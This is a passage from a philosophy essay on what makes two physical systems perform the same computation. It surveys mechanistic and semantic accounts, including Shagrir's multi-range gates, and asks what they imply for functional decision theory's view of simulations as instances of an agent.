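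Piccinini replied in 2015 that a mechanistic explanation needs only the relevant details at the relevant level. He argued that a computational description constrains structure, because it requires vehicles that can vary in the right number of ways and parts that can respond to the variation. Dimitri Coelho Mollo, who also defends a mechanistic view, objects that this standard is too easy to meet. Any functional description puts some weak limit on what could satisfy it, so if that were enough to make an explanation mechanistic, calling it "mechanistic" would add nothing.

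Coelho Mollo therefore holds that a system's function determines which computation it performs, while its mechanism explains how it performs that computation. For example, one gate might treat anything below 2 volts as low, another might treat anything below 3 volts as low, and a third might work with water levels in tanks. Their physical descriptions differ, but each sorts its inputs into two classes and pairs the classes with outputs in the same pattern. On Coelho Mollo's view, they perform the same computation through different mechanisms.

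An FDT agent should welcome this amendment, because it allows a brain and a computer to perform the same computation.

Fuentes resists the division, holding that an abstract mechanism is still a mechanism. His example is a half-adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits. Its sum digit is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and its carry digit is 1 when both are. We can describe the circuit as a particular arrangement of transistors, or as a particular arrangement of logic gates without mentioning transistors. The description in terms of gates still breaks the system into parts with tasks. We can also give only the table of inputs and outputs. Fuentes says that the table alone describes a "medium-independent functional property", not a mechanism. He says the same of Piccinini's example of the device for raising numbers to powers, when it is described without any account of its parts.

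The distinction matches the one between algorithms and functions, which Yudkowsky and Soares leave unclear. Two systems that share a table compute the same function, while two that also share an arrangement of gates have something like an algorithm in common. The agent needs Fuentes's abstract mechanisms only if she counts instances by algorithm, since the table is enough for counting by function. But whether two systems share a mechanism depends partly on the vocabulary used to describe them. Fuentes allows that one can decompose a digital system into logic gates or into the cells of a cellular automaton, and two systems that match in one vocabulary might not match in the other.

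Shagrir's review raises a related complaint, that the word "mechanism" excludes nothing. Planets, stomachs and random-digit generators are all mechanisms in the broad sense that philosophers of science use. The clauses about function, medium independence and the rule exclude them, and philosophers with no interest in mechanisms have used all three. One could even add a requirement of meaning and have an account that was both mechanistic and semantic. Piccinini's replies on his blog support this to some extent, since he grants one questioner that a thing with no parts could perform a computation, as a "degenerate" case. The complaint doesn't undermine the definition, but it does suggest that someone who borrows the account for another purpose can take only the clauses she wants.

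### Locks, sprinklers and neurons

The most damaging objection comes from Maley, Piccinini's co-author on the theory of functions. He asks in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* (2023) how anyone could tell that a system's rule is medium-independent.

We might apply the account by checking which properties of its inputs a system responds to. A cylinder lock takes as input the pattern of heights along a key, and it turns if the pattern lifts every pin to the right level. Within reason, the key's material, colour and temperature make no difference. The lock is a mechanism with a function, and it follows a rule that depends on one property of its vehicles, so by this test it computes. The same is true of lawn sprinklers, torque wrenches and the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine with spinning weights. The account defines computing as following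 such a rule, and locks are made to do that, so it doesn't help to object that locks aren't for computing.

Alternatively, the rule might be medium-independent by definition, as the rules of abstract automata are. This works for artificial computers, which engineers build to follow such rules. But brains don't come with predefined rules, so on this reading a brain could qualify only if somebody stipulated that it did. The account was meant to make such stipulation unnecessary.

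Fuentes replies that Maley relies on the 2015 definition. The 2020 version requires both the mechanism and its vehicles to be multiply realisable, meaning that they could be made in ways that differ in the properties that matter to how the thing works. A lock that responds only to shape fails this test, but Fuentes concedes that it passes under a broader view of its function. If that function is to open only for the right pattern, a magnetic card reader can do the same job with different inputs and outputs, and the lock implements a small computation. The sprinkler's speed of rotation, by contrast, depends on the water pressure, but over a wide range nobody's goals depend on the exact relation between them, so computing that relation is not part of the sprinkler's function.

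The concession about the lock seems right and seems to do little damage to the account. A lock that checks a pattern does something quite close to what a computer does when it checks a password. The reply also shows how much now depends on how broadly we describe a thing's function, and Fuentes offers no general rule for deciding this.

A harder example is the differential gear. It lets a car's left and right wheels turn at different speeds in a bend, and twentieth-century mechanical analog computers used the same gear to do arithmetic. The rule and the sensitivity are the same in both machines, so Maley argues that the mechanistic account must classify both gears alike. He thinks the real difference is that rotation represents a number in the computer but nothing in the car.

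A mechanist might reply by comparing the gear in the car to the mousetrap. An electrical signal with the same value could replace the gear's rotation in the analog computer, given suitable parts around it, but it would not serve the driver's purpose in the car, where the gear has to turn actual wheels. We can check whether a substitute would serve the purpose without asking what the rotation represents. If this reply works, medium independence belongs to a component in its setting and not to the component alone.

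Locks that compute are no more of a problem for an FDT agent than rocks that perform trivial computations, but Maley's remarks about neurons should concern her more. Piccinini and Sonya Bahar argued in 2013 that the electrical spikes of neurons are medium-independent, partly because a silicon circuit could produce the same patterns. Maley answers that this shows only that spikes are multiply realisable. Corkscrews are multiply realisable too, but they aren't medium-independent, because they have to work on corks. He does think that spikes pass the official test, since the equations that describe them mention voltage and ignore other properties, but only in the same sense that the lock does.

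More broadly, Rescorla doubts that medium-independent descriptions help explain minds. He grants that engineers routinely describe computers this way. But he observes that psychologists who study perception describe it by what it represents, such as the shapes and sizes of objects, and want to know how brain tissue carries it out. He suggests that a level of description between those two, free of both meaning and biology, may be an "idle wheel" that explains nothing. He adds that Piccinini's book takes its examples almost entirely from artificial computers.

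FDT needs that intermediate level, or a substitute for it, if a simulation on a laptop is to share the agent's deliberation. Rescorla proposes representation instead. The agent's deliberation and the simulation's might be the same because both are about two boxes and a million dollars, whatever the agent and the laptop are made of. Similarly, he argues that a computer can add numbers only if it can represent them. Piccinini's adder, as Piccinini acknowledges, strictly speaking only turns strings of digits into other strings.

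## Semantic accounts from Fodor to Shagrir and Egan

A semantic account could imply that an agent and her simulation perform the same computation because their states represent the same things. On such an account, the content of a system's states, meaning what they represent, would help determine which computation the system performs. Jerry Fodor, whose books and essays made semantic accounts popular in the philosophy of mind, gave content a smaller role. He used it only to distinguish systems that compute from systems that don't.

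### Fodor's symbols and their syntax

Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation". The planets move according to mathematical functions, so someone could describe the solar system as if it computed those functions, but nothing in it stands for anything. An adding machine, by contrast, contains numerals that stand for numbers. As Shagrir (2022) explains in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Fodor nevertheless denied that content determines which computation a system performs. He held that syntax, meaning the form of the symbols and how they combine, determines it.

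In a 1980 essay that Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*, Fodor describes computational processes as "both symbolic and formal". They are symbolic because they operate on representations, and formal because what they do to a representation depends on its syntax, not on its meaning or truth.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* illustrates the idea with an inference about a whale. The hypothesis of the title, which Fodor revived in 1975, is that people think in an inner language with words and sentences of its own. A machine could draw the inference as follows:

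1. Its memory contains the sentences "Whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale".
2. It has a rule: given a sentence of the form "Fs are Gs" and another of the form "*a* is an F", write "*a* is a G".
3. It compares the two sentences letter by letter, finds that "whale" fills the F position in both, and writes "Moby Dick is a mammal".

The machine needs no information about whales. It would treat "blorks are gleeps" in the same way. But whatever the words mean, if both premises are true, the conclusion is true too. Logicians write $K \vdash p$ when the rules lead from a set of sentences $K$ to the sentence $p$, and $K \models p$ when $p$ is true under every interpretation that makes all of $K$ true. With suitable rules, the two relations coincide:

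$$K \vdash p \quad\text{if and only if}\quad K \models p$$

So a device that responds only to the form of its symbols can still reliably derive true conclusions from true premises. Fodor credited this insight to Alan Turing and thought it explained how a physical mechanism could be rational.

Fodor concluded that if mental processes are formal, it makes no difference to them whether their representations are true, or even whether the things represented exist. His example is Terry Winograd's program of the early 1970s, which appeared to stack blocks on request, report where they were and discuss its plans in something close to English. The blocks didn't exist, but Winograd had arranged the machine's memory as it would have been if they did. This made the machine, in Fodor's words, "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". Similarly, a predictor's simulation of an agent facing Newcomb's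 boxes has no real boxes, but on Fodor's view that is no reason to deny that it computes what she computes.

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn also required that the symbols be language-like, with parts that combine into meaningful wholes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the mathematical theory of computation contains no such requirement. A Turing machine can check whether a string contains an even number of *a*s, although no part of the string is a word and the whole is neither true nor false. Computability theorists call any set of strings a "language", whether or not it has a grammar like that of English.

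The requirement also excludes most neural networks and analog computers. Lord Kelvin's tide-predicting machine of 1873 calculated the height of the tide without sentences, using toothed wheels that simulated the motions of the sun and moon. Fodor himself allowed that rotating a mental image might be a formal operation, even though an image has no obvious syntax. The requirement would also make FDT depend on psychology, because if brains turned out not to use sentence-like symbols, the agent would not compute her own decision function.

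### Wide, narrow and mathematical content

Other philosophers hold that content helps determine which computation a system performs, but they disagree about what kind of content matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares their views using a variant of one of Putnam's thought experiments. A and B are physically identical creatures in different places. A lives among lakes and rivers of water and produces a symbol S when she sees water, thinks about it or plans to drink some. B lives among lakes and rivers of twater, a liquid that looks just like water but is physically different. B produces a physically identical symbol in the same circumstances, but hers appears to stand for twater.

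*Wide content* depends partly on a system's surroundings. It is usually the thing the symbol stands for. Tyler Burge holds that wide content individuates the computational states psychologists study, so on his view A and B are in different computational states when they look at their lakes. *Narrow content* depends only on what is inside the system. Gabriel Segal and others who favour it hold that A and B are in the same state.

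Frances Egan thinks that neither kind of content individuates computations. In her view, a computational theory of the mind models a causal process as a mathematical one, and the only contents it needs are *mathematical contents*, the numbers and other mathematical objects that the computed function relates. *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* gives the example of a system that adds. A theorist maps patterns of firing neurons to numbers, so that the inputs correspond to the numbers added and the outputs to their sums. Similarly, the system that guides a reaching hand computes the difference between two vectors. On Egan's view, A and B therefore compute the same functions, regardless of what their lakes contain.

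An FDT agent should not use wide content to decide which systems are instances of her. Suppose that A and B play the twin prisoner's dilemma. They have the same physical structure and receive the same signals, so, barring accidents, they will both cooperate or both defect. But if wide content individuates their computations, they compute different functions whenever their reasoning involves the local liquid. Even their inputs differ, because A has beliefs about water and B has beliefs about twater. A would then have to exclude B from her instances, although B's choice is certain to match hers. A defender of wide content could reply that A and B share something narrower that makes their choices match. That is probably true, but then A should look for that narrower thing.

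Mathematical content seems to suit FDT much better, since FDT already describes a decision as the output of a mathematical function. But it is hard to say what makes one assignment of mathematical objects the right one. In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Facchin (2024) argues that Egan's contents fail several tests that philosophers generally apply to theories of content, including determinacy.

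In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir makes a related criticism using the example of a robot arm. A gate receives one voltage from each side of the arm's gripping surface, and its output is high unless both inputs are low. In one robot, a high input means that something is pressing on that side, and a high output means that something is pressing on at least one side, so the gate computes OR. In another robot, a low input means that something is pressing on that side, and a low output means that something is pressing on both sides, so the same gate computes AND. Each interpretation explains the movement of one of the arms, so Egan's reason for dismissing strange interpretations, that they explain nothing, doesn't apply to either. Shagrir concludes that something outside the gate must settle which function it computes, and he thinks the best candidate is what the voltages represent.

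This is a good objection to Egan, but it matters less to an FDT agent. The two descriptions of the gate differ only by relabelling, so the output voltage depends on the input voltages in the same way under both. The agent would need to worry only if content could also change how physical states are grouped.

Shagrir agrees with Burge that content helps to individuate computations, and with Egan that many differences in content make no difference to the computation. He argues that the computation depends on which of a system's physical states have the same content as one another. States that share a content count as one computational state, whatever the content is.

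| View | What settles which computation a system performs | Do A and B perform the same one? |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor | The syntax of its symbols | Yes |
| Burge | What its states stand for, which depends partly on the surroundings | No |
| Segal | Content that depends only on what is inside the system | Yes |
| Egan | The mathematical function that models its causal organisation | Yes |
| Shagrir | The formal structure that results from grouping together states with the same content | Yes, because exchanging water for twater regroups nothing |

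On Shagrir's view, physical duplicates could still perform different computations in other cases, for example if two inner states both stood for one liquid in a creature's surroundings, but the same two states stood for different liquids in her duplicate's.

### Computing as modelling

Having representations is not enough to make something a computer. A shredder takes in pages full of meaningful sentences, and nobody thinks that it computes. Shagrir therefore adds that a computing system must model something, which he calls its target. Suppose a process in the system takes each physical input to a physical output. The system computes if it meets three conditions:

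1. *Mirroring.* The relation between the inputs and outputs has the same mathematical form as some relation in the target.
2. *Implementation.* The process implements a formal structure, such as an automaton or an abstract network, and the structure's input-output function has that same form.
3. *Representation.* The inputs and outputs represent the things in the target that stand in the relation.

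Shagrir's main example is a network in the brainstem that helps to control the eyes. When you turn your head, your eyes turn the other way at the same speed, which keeps the scene steady. The organs of balance behind the ears detect how fast the head is moving, but the muscles also need a signal that tells them where to hold the eyes. Recordings from the 1960s onwards showed that some cells fire in proportion to the head's velocity and others in proportion to the eye's position. The neuroscientist David Robinson inferred that some network must convert velocity into position. The mathematical operation that does this is integration, which adds up velocity over time. If $E$ is the position of the eye and $\dot{E}$ its velocity, then

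$$E(t) = E(0) + \int_0^t \dot{E}(s)\,ds$$

For example, an eye that starts straight ahead and turns at 20 degrees per second for a quarter of a second ends up 5 degrees to one side. This relation between velocity and position would hold even if there were no brains. In the brain, a signal for 20 degrees per second reaches the network for a quarter of a second, and the network's output changes from the signal for "straight ahead" to the signal for "5 degrees". So the network's signals are related to each other in the same way as the eye's velocity and position. The network also implements an abstract structure that integrates, and its signals represent the eye's movements, so it meets all three conditions.

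The network also seems to mirror the eye in a way the definition doesn't require. People can hold their eyes still for dozens of seconds in complete darkness, so something must store the eye's position after the velocity signal stops. Neuroscientists model this memory as a network with a continuous line of stable states. Each point on the line is a pattern of activity across all the cells and corresponds to one position of the eye. Nearby points correspond to nearby positions.

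In the dark the eyes drift, usually by less than one degree per second. Shagrir treats this as a flaw in the memory, but someone could say that the network correctly computes a function slightly different from integration. Content alone doesn't seem to rule this out, because the drifting signal still matches where the eye is pointing. The drift is an error because the network's task is to hold the eye still. If so, the semantic account needs something like Piccinini's teleological functions to meet the requirement about error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that the semantic account has the same trouble with malfunctions as the causal one.

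The conditions do exclude shredders and some less obvious cases. A film projector shows a series of pictures, each representing a scene. If someone cut up the film and rearranged it, the projector would go through the same process, so that process doesn't mirror any relation between the scenes. Shagrir also considers a children's addition table in which a mechanism connects the squares marked 3 and 4 to a square marked 7. Someone could relabel the last square "8" without altering the mechanism, so the mechanism doesn't implement addition.

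Shagrir places few requirements on the representations. They needn't be mental, have the structure of sentences, or occur anywhere except at the inputs and outputs. A two-layer neural network, for example, has nothing between its inputs and outputs that could represent anything.

A predictor's simulation of the agent fits this definition rather well. Its target is the agent, its inputs represent what she sees, and its outputs represent what she chooses. But the agent's brain models the boxes and the money, not herself. If two systems had to share a target to perform the same computation, the simulation would not be an instance of her. Shagrir doesn't require a shared target, since he thinks a change in what the states represent changes the computation only if it regroups those states.

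### Where content comes from

A semantic account is only as objective as the content it relies on. Philosophers who want to naturalise content try to explain it in terms that don't mention meaning. Fodor wrote that "if aboutness is real, it must really be something else". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes one popular approach, on which thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. In *The Elm and the Expert*, Fodor tried to combine such a theory with the view that the mind is a computer. Brook and Stainton's *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (1997) describes the resulting view as one on which content consists only of causal or lawlike relations between brain states and the world.

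A causal theory has to allow for mistakes. On a dark night, a horse may cause someone to think "cow". If her symbol stood for whatever caused it, it would mean "cow or horse", and she could never be wrong. Some philosophers therefore add a function that the symbol acquired through learning or evolution. Shagrir doubts that anyone has produced a fully satisfactory theory of this kind, and his account of computation doesn't depend on one.

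The contents of a laptop's states seem to have a simpler origin, since they depend at least partly on the laptop's designers and users. This makes it harder to say that computation is objective. Shagrir settles for partial objectivity. He claims that some systems, perhaps including brains, have only objective computational properties, and that every computing system has at least some objective ones. Colombo, in a review of *The Nature of Physical Computation*, questions both claims. Brains are a poor example because it is still disputed whether they compute at all. The objective features of a laptop are mainly features of its design, which Shagrir doesn't regard as essential to its being a computer.

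Egan denies that content needs any such foundation. She calls the content that psychologists ascribe to brain states a "gloss", an informal description that serves some purpose. When a frog snaps at a fly, a theorist may interpret its brain state as meaning "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", depending on whether the theorist is interested in the frog's place in its environment, its survival or the mechanism that catches prey. The theorist can also use the gloss to sort the frog's snaps into successes and mistakes. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, presents this view as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism about the mind.

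Critics reply that neuroscientists need content even to describe mechanisms. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, point out that researchers often revise their view of which neural activity is the vehicle based on what they think it represents. They may start with a single cell's firing rate and end with the timing of its spikes or the activity of a whole population of cells. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues that in some areas of the field, content is a genuine part of the explanation. The argument about revising vehicles shows that content helps scientists discover computations, but it doesn't quite show that content makes them the computations they are, since something can help identify a computation without being part of it.

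Each account of where content comes from has a version on which nearly everything computes. If carrying information is enough for content, limited pancomputationalism returns. If anyone may assign content at will, someone could let the states of a stomach stand for numbers, and the stomach would then process representations of numbers.

Shagrir answers that even if the stomach carried information and so performed some computation, digestion would not be that computation, because food doesn't break down in virtue of what the stomach's states represent. He also thinks it more reasonable to say that stomachs and rocks represent nothing until somebody uses them to represent something. He accepts only that every physical system *could* compute in the right circumstances, and its states would still have to meet the mirroring and implementation conditions.

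This protects the account from triviality, but mostly because of those two conditions. Derived content raises a different problem for an FDT agent. Suppose the contents of a simulation's states depend entirely on its owner, who then dies, and nobody else knows how to read it. On Shagrir's account, the simulation has stopped computing. Yet the machine still goes through the same states, and its outputs match the agent's as reliably as before. Shagrir can say that it still implements the same formal structures, since he holds that implementation doesn't involve content. But then implementation seems to be what the agent should care about.

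### Piccinini's objections and Shagrir's replies

Piccinini thinks that computation doesn't require representation. In *Does Computation Require Representation?* he observes that a computer can alphabetise meaningless strings of letters. Rescorla offers a simpler counterexample, a vending machine with three internal states that accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins and dispenses Coke and change. The machine implements an automaton whose states don't need to mean anything.

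Shagrir replies that the vending machine doesn't compute. It implements an automaton, but so does almost everything. He thinks talk of computing with meaningless strings derives from talk of computing with strings that stand for something, such as numbers. His view is easier to accept for the vending machine than for the computer. A laptop sorts random letters the same way it sorts a list of names, and it would be odd if only the second task were computation.

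Piccinini also argues that semantic accounts could make some theories of the mind circular. Many philosophers hope to explain mental content in non-mental terms, at least partly by appealing to the computations the brain performs. But if we can't say which computations those are without mentioning content, the explanation assumes what it was supposed to explain. Shagrir agrees that this would be circular, but answers that a computational theory of the mind can still be naturalistic if it also explains, in non-semantic terms, the content on which the computations depend.

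The reply is sound, but not every theory of content is compatible with it. Someone who explains content by causal relations to the world can accept it, since dogs can cause a brain state whether or not the brain computes, but someone who explains a state's content by its role in the brain's computations can't. So a semantic account of computation leaves naturalism possible but rules out one of the more popular ways of achieving it.

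Another objection, from Piccinini, is that theories of mental content don't apply to laptops, so anyone who individuates the mind's computations by such content can't say what a computing mind shares with a computing laptop. He argues that saying this requires a way of individuating computations that doesn't depend on content. Shagrir replies that minds and laptops do share something, because content individuates the computations of both, even though it has different sources, perhaps causal relations in the brain and human conventions in the laptop.

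An FDT agent wants to know whether her brain and a particular laptop perform the *same* computation, and learning that both have content of some sort doesn't tell her. She can build a better answer from Shagrir's account. Content groups the brain's physical states in one way and the laptop's in another, and each grouping gives a formal structure. She can then compare the two structures without comparing the contents. This would answer Piccinini, but it also means that content plays no further role once the states are grouped.

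The last objection is that changing the content of a system's states doesn't seem to change its computation. In a calculator, the digits 0 and 1 stand for the numbers zero and one. If we decided they stood for an apple and an orange, the calculator would still perform the same computation. Its circuits respond to the digits and not to what we mean by them, so it's hard to see how meaning could matter to the computation.

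Shagrir agrees about the calculator and agrees that computational processes are insensitive to content, but he distinguishes what a process responds to from what makes it a computation of a certain type. If the two digits stood for fruit instead of numbers, they would still have different contents, so the states would be grouped as before. He claims that other changes of content do alter the grouping, and that the system then performs a different computation although nothing inside it has changed. His evidence comes from devices that implement two different automata at once, where content typically determines which automaton counts as the device's computation.

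## Shagrir's argument from devices that compute two functions at once

Shagrir describes an electronic gate, P, with two input wires and one output wire. It responds to three ranges of voltage: high (H, 7–10 volts), medium (M, 4–6 volts) and low (L, 0–3 volts). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so a table of its behavior needs only six rows.

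| Inputs | Output of P | If only H counts as 1 | If M and H both count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, H | H | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| H, M | M | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| H, L | M | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| M, M | M | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| M, L | M | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| L, L | L | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If only high voltages count as 1, the output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so P is an AND gate. If medium and high voltages both count as 1, the output is 1 unless both inputs are 0, so P is an OR gate. P therefore implements two different computations at once through the same physical properties, which Shagrir calls simultaneous implementation.

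This claim is much weaker than Putnam's. Putnam grouped the rock's states after the fact, based on whatever the rock happened to do. The groups in P are voltage ranges that are the same on every wire and hold for inputs that nobody has tried yet, so the gate meets the conditions that Chalmers and others set for implementation. Some groupings also don't work. Suppose someone counted low and high voltages as 1 and medium voltages as 0. Two low inputs would be 1, 1, and so would a low input with a high one. But P gives a low output (1) in the first case and a medium output (0) in the second, so the inputs 1, 1 don't determine the output. There are only three ways to sort three ranges into two groups, and the physics of the gate rules out this one.

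### Regrouping and relabelling

A gate with only two ranges can also change from AND to OR, but only the labels 0 and 1 are swapped, and the two groups of voltages stay the same. In P, the medium voltages move from one group to the other. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that philosophers have often conflated these two cases. They call the ambiguity of the two-range gate interpretative and the ambiguity of P functional. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) use "indeterminacy" for any case in which a fixed physical system might be computing several functions and no fact determines which.

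Relabelling can do more than exchange true and false. Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe an adder that becomes a multiplier when its user reads every number $x$ as $2^x$, because

$$2^x \times 2^y = 2^{x+y}$$

When the machine adds 1 and 2 to get 3, this user sees it multiply 2 by 4 to get 8. Slide rules worked the same way. Sliding one rule along the other adds two lengths, but the marks are spaced logarithmically, so the user reads off a product. Still, anyone who knows the sum can work out the product, and vice versa. The adder and the multiplier are related in the same way as MacAskill's two calculators.

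In P, regrouping and relabelling are hard to tell apart, because swapping 0 and 1 also turns AND into OR. Shagrir uses a second gate, Q, to distinguish them. Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and medium otherwise.

| Inputs | Output of Q | If only H counts as 1 | If M and H both count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, H | M | 1, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| H, M | H | 1, 0 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
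| H, L | H | 1, 0 → 1 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| M, M | M | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| M, L | M | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| L, L | L | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If only high voltages count as 1, Q computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. If medium voltages count as 1 too, Q computes OR. No relabelling turns XOR into OR, because exchanging symbols, even on one wire at a time, doesn't change how many input pairs share an output. Of the four possible input pairs, XOR gives one output for two and the other output for the remaining two, while OR gives the same output for three. The requirement of determinacy allowed for differences in labelling, but the two functions Q computes differ by more than that.

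Regrouping can therefore lose information, which MacAskill's minus sign could not. With the calculators, knowing what one display showed was enough to know what the other showed. But suppose an agent knows that the XOR of two particular values is 0. She can infer that Q, given those values, will output less than 7 volts, but not whether the output will be low or medium, because XOR doesn't distinguish them. If the next component in the machine responds to medium voltages exactly as it does to high ones, and differently to low ones, she doesn't know what that component will do.

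A third gate, R, outputs the lower of its two inputs. It is an AND gate wherever someone draws the line between 0 and 1, because the output is above the line only if both inputs are. But the inputs it computes AND for still depend on the grouping. When both inputs are medium, R computes the AND of 0 and 0 on one grouping and the AND of 1 and 1 on the other. This matters to FDT because the variable in its equation stands for the agent's function at one particular input. Even if she knew that a device computed her function, on one grouping it might be computing it for a case where she sees a full box, and on another for a case where she sees an empty box.

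Such gates can form larger machines. If P and Q receive the same two inputs and only high voltages count as 1, they form a half-adder, with Q supplying the sum digit and P the carry. If medium voltages also count as 1, the same machine is a pair of OR gates. Shagrir claims that for any automaton, someone could build a device that implements both it and another automaton with the same number of gates and the same amount of memory. The two automata would rarely be equivalent. He reports a proof by Fresco, Copeland and Wolf that the chance of equivalence is close to zero once a function involves five or more dual gates.

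He grants that such machines might be costly and inefficient, and that most physical systems may implement only one automaton of a given size. We also can't choose the second automaton, since it depends on how the gates respond to the medium range. A device built from P and Q therefore doesn't support the claim that a wall implements a word processor. But it may be harder to rule out multiple automata in brains than in laptops. Papayannopoulos and colleagues point out that grouping the local processes in the different parts of a large neuron in different ways can give different, equally legitimate structures.

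### The master argument

Shagrir uses these devices in what he calls the master argument for the semantic view:

1. A physical system can implement several different automata at once.
2. When we classify the system by the computation it performs, we may take one of these automata into account in one context and another in a different context.
3. So something must determine which automaton we take into account in a given context.
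4. What determines it is, at least in part, the content of the system's states.

It follows that the computation a system performs depends partly on what its states represent.

The second premise rests on a comparison between two machines. One is the half-adder made of P and Q. The other also adds, but no regrouping turns it into a pair of OR gates. If two people use these machines for addition, Shagrir thinks we should say they perform the same computation, regardless of what else one of them implements. If the owner of the P and Q machine then uses it for a different task that relies on the pair of OR gates, the machines no longer perform the same computation, although nothing inside either has changed.

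One possible objection to the third premise is that it asks for too much. A physicist can group a bar of wood with a bar of metal because they have the same temperature, without anything further to single out temperature from their other properties. Shagrir agrees, and says the same is true of implementation: two machines that implement an adder are alike in that respect, and there is no more to explain. But our classification of the half-adder changed when its task did, and its voltages can't explain the change because they stayed the same.

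For the fourth premise, he imagines that P is part of a sensor. If low and medium outputs stand for apples and high outputs stand for oranges, the sensor computes AND. If someone then moves it to a place where medium outputs also stand for oranges, it computes OR.

Sometimes the contents of the inputs and outputs fit both automata equally well. Shagrir then looks at the internal states, and if two of them have different contents, he prefers the automaton that distinguishes them. But internal states may have no content, and in a note to *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018) he accepts that the identity of the computation is then "truly" indeterminate. So even the semantic view, as its main defender states it, doesn't always determine which computation a device performs.

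A decision theorist can accept the first premise without accepting the rest of the argument. Shagrir insists that implementation doesn't involve content and that a theory of implementation can allow a device to implement several computations at once. Chalmers, whose theory he has in mind, also sees no problem with this. An agent can find out whether her function is one of those a device implements without knowing what anyone uses the device for. But as gate Q shows, she sometimes also needs to know which differences between outputs have consequences. Shagrir and his critics disagree about whether content or something else supplies that knowledge.

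### Answers that stay inside the device

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, refuses to choose between AND and OR, and holds that the table of voltages fully specifies the computation. On this view, P processes three types of digit, and we sort them into two groups afterwards for our own purposes.

He treats the two-range gates in the same way. One gate outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts, and the other outputs 0 volts only when both are at 0 volts. Either could serve as an AND gate in some machine. But an engineer who put both into one machine could tell them apart by their behavior, without deciding what any voltage stands for.

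This gives each device exactly one computation, but almost no two devices would perform the same one. Dewhurst admits that his argument, taken to its extreme, might imply that "no two systems are computationally equivalent". If one gate's low range starts at 0.1 volts and another's starts at 0.11, the gates have different tables. Fresco (2021), in *Long-arm functional individuation of computation*, observes that two ordinary AND gates in one smartphone would then count as computing different things, even if the same manufacturer made them from the same blueprint.

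Dewhurst isn't sure how to respond. He suggests that experts could tell us which physical differences matter, as they do when they compare two people's hearts and arteries, which are never exactly alike. Shagrir answers that experts need several properties to choose from. A physicist who treats the wooden bar and the metal bar as alike has picked temperature out of many physical properties. But on Dewhurst's view, a gate has only one computational property, its whole pattern of voltages, so if two gates differ in that pattern, no expert can find another computational property that they share.

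Dewhurst has a term for what the two gates have in common. He says that a three-range adder and an ordinary one are "algorithmically" equivalent although they are computationally distinct. This relation is close to the one an FDT agent is looking for. But Dewhurst also agrees with Shagrir that a gate's logical status is indeterminate until someone assigns or identifies its content. He therefore keeps content out of computation by treating the agent's question as one about something other than computational identity.

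Coelho Mollo follows Dewhurst in separating computation from logic, but he doesn't define computations by voltages. He puts all the inputs that a device treats alike into one equivalence class, so a gate that works with voltages can perform the same computation as one that works with water. But because the names of the classes are arbitrary, neither gate counts as computing AND rather than OR.

That last result is not a problem for FDT, because in a two-range gate the two descriptions differ only by relabelling. P is a more awkward case because it has three classes, so it never performs the same computation as an ordinary AND gate, even inside a machine that uses it as an AND gate. Coelho Mollo thinks this is correct, since a three-range device is more versatile.

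Shagrir finds this view hard to believe. If a factory made a batch of sensors that all worked by implementing the same automaton, and some later turned out to implement a second automaton as well, he thinks we would still treat the whole batch as computationally the same. On the view he is attacking, a single cell that switched at one extra value would make a sensor a different kind of computer. Analog devices, which have no fixed thresholds, might also never match one another.

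His other objection is that scientists count naming the mathematical function a system computes as a computational explanation. They explain how a visual system finds edges, or how the brainstem tracks eye position, in this way, and they don't withdraw the explanation when they learn that the cells respond to further differences. Fresco makes the same objection using a visual neuron in the locust, which is thought to multiply two quantities so that the insect jumps away from an approaching object at the right time. On Coelho Mollo's view, describing the neuron as multiplying helps to explain the jump but doesn't identify the computation it performs.

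Coelho Mollo can reply that a device's teleological function makes some of its physical differences irrelevant. If nothing in a machine depends on the difference between low and medium voltages, then P has only two voltage classes in that machine. This amendment seems sensible, but it gives up the idea that we can identify the computation from the device alone, because the number of classes now depends on the rest of the machine.

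The joint proposal of Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, is a response to Dewhurst that stays closer to his own terms. They argue that a mechanist can keep computational equivalence, and that two systems perform the same computation if they meet three conditions:

- they process the same number of different digits;
- they have the same number of processing units;
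- their digits stand in the same input-output relations, as the larger system uses them.

The gates that start at 0.1 and 0.11 volts now match, and so do electrical and hydraulic AND gates. Fresco and Miłkowski don't require the parts to be interchangeable. The IBM 709 used vacuum tubes and the IBM 7090 used transistors, and a tube couldn't have replaced a transistor without converting the signals, but the two machines had the same circuit logic.

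They accept that a device may still be indeterminate between conjunction and disjunction, and that a three-digit adder and a two-digit adder perform different computations although they compute the same sums. These results may be tolerable in a theory of what computers are, but the second condition is a bad one for FDT, because a brain and a laptop are very unlikely to have the same number of processing units, however faithfully the laptop reproduces the brain's decisions. An agent who counted instances by function would have to drop both that condition and the requirement about the number of digits.

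### Answers that look outside it

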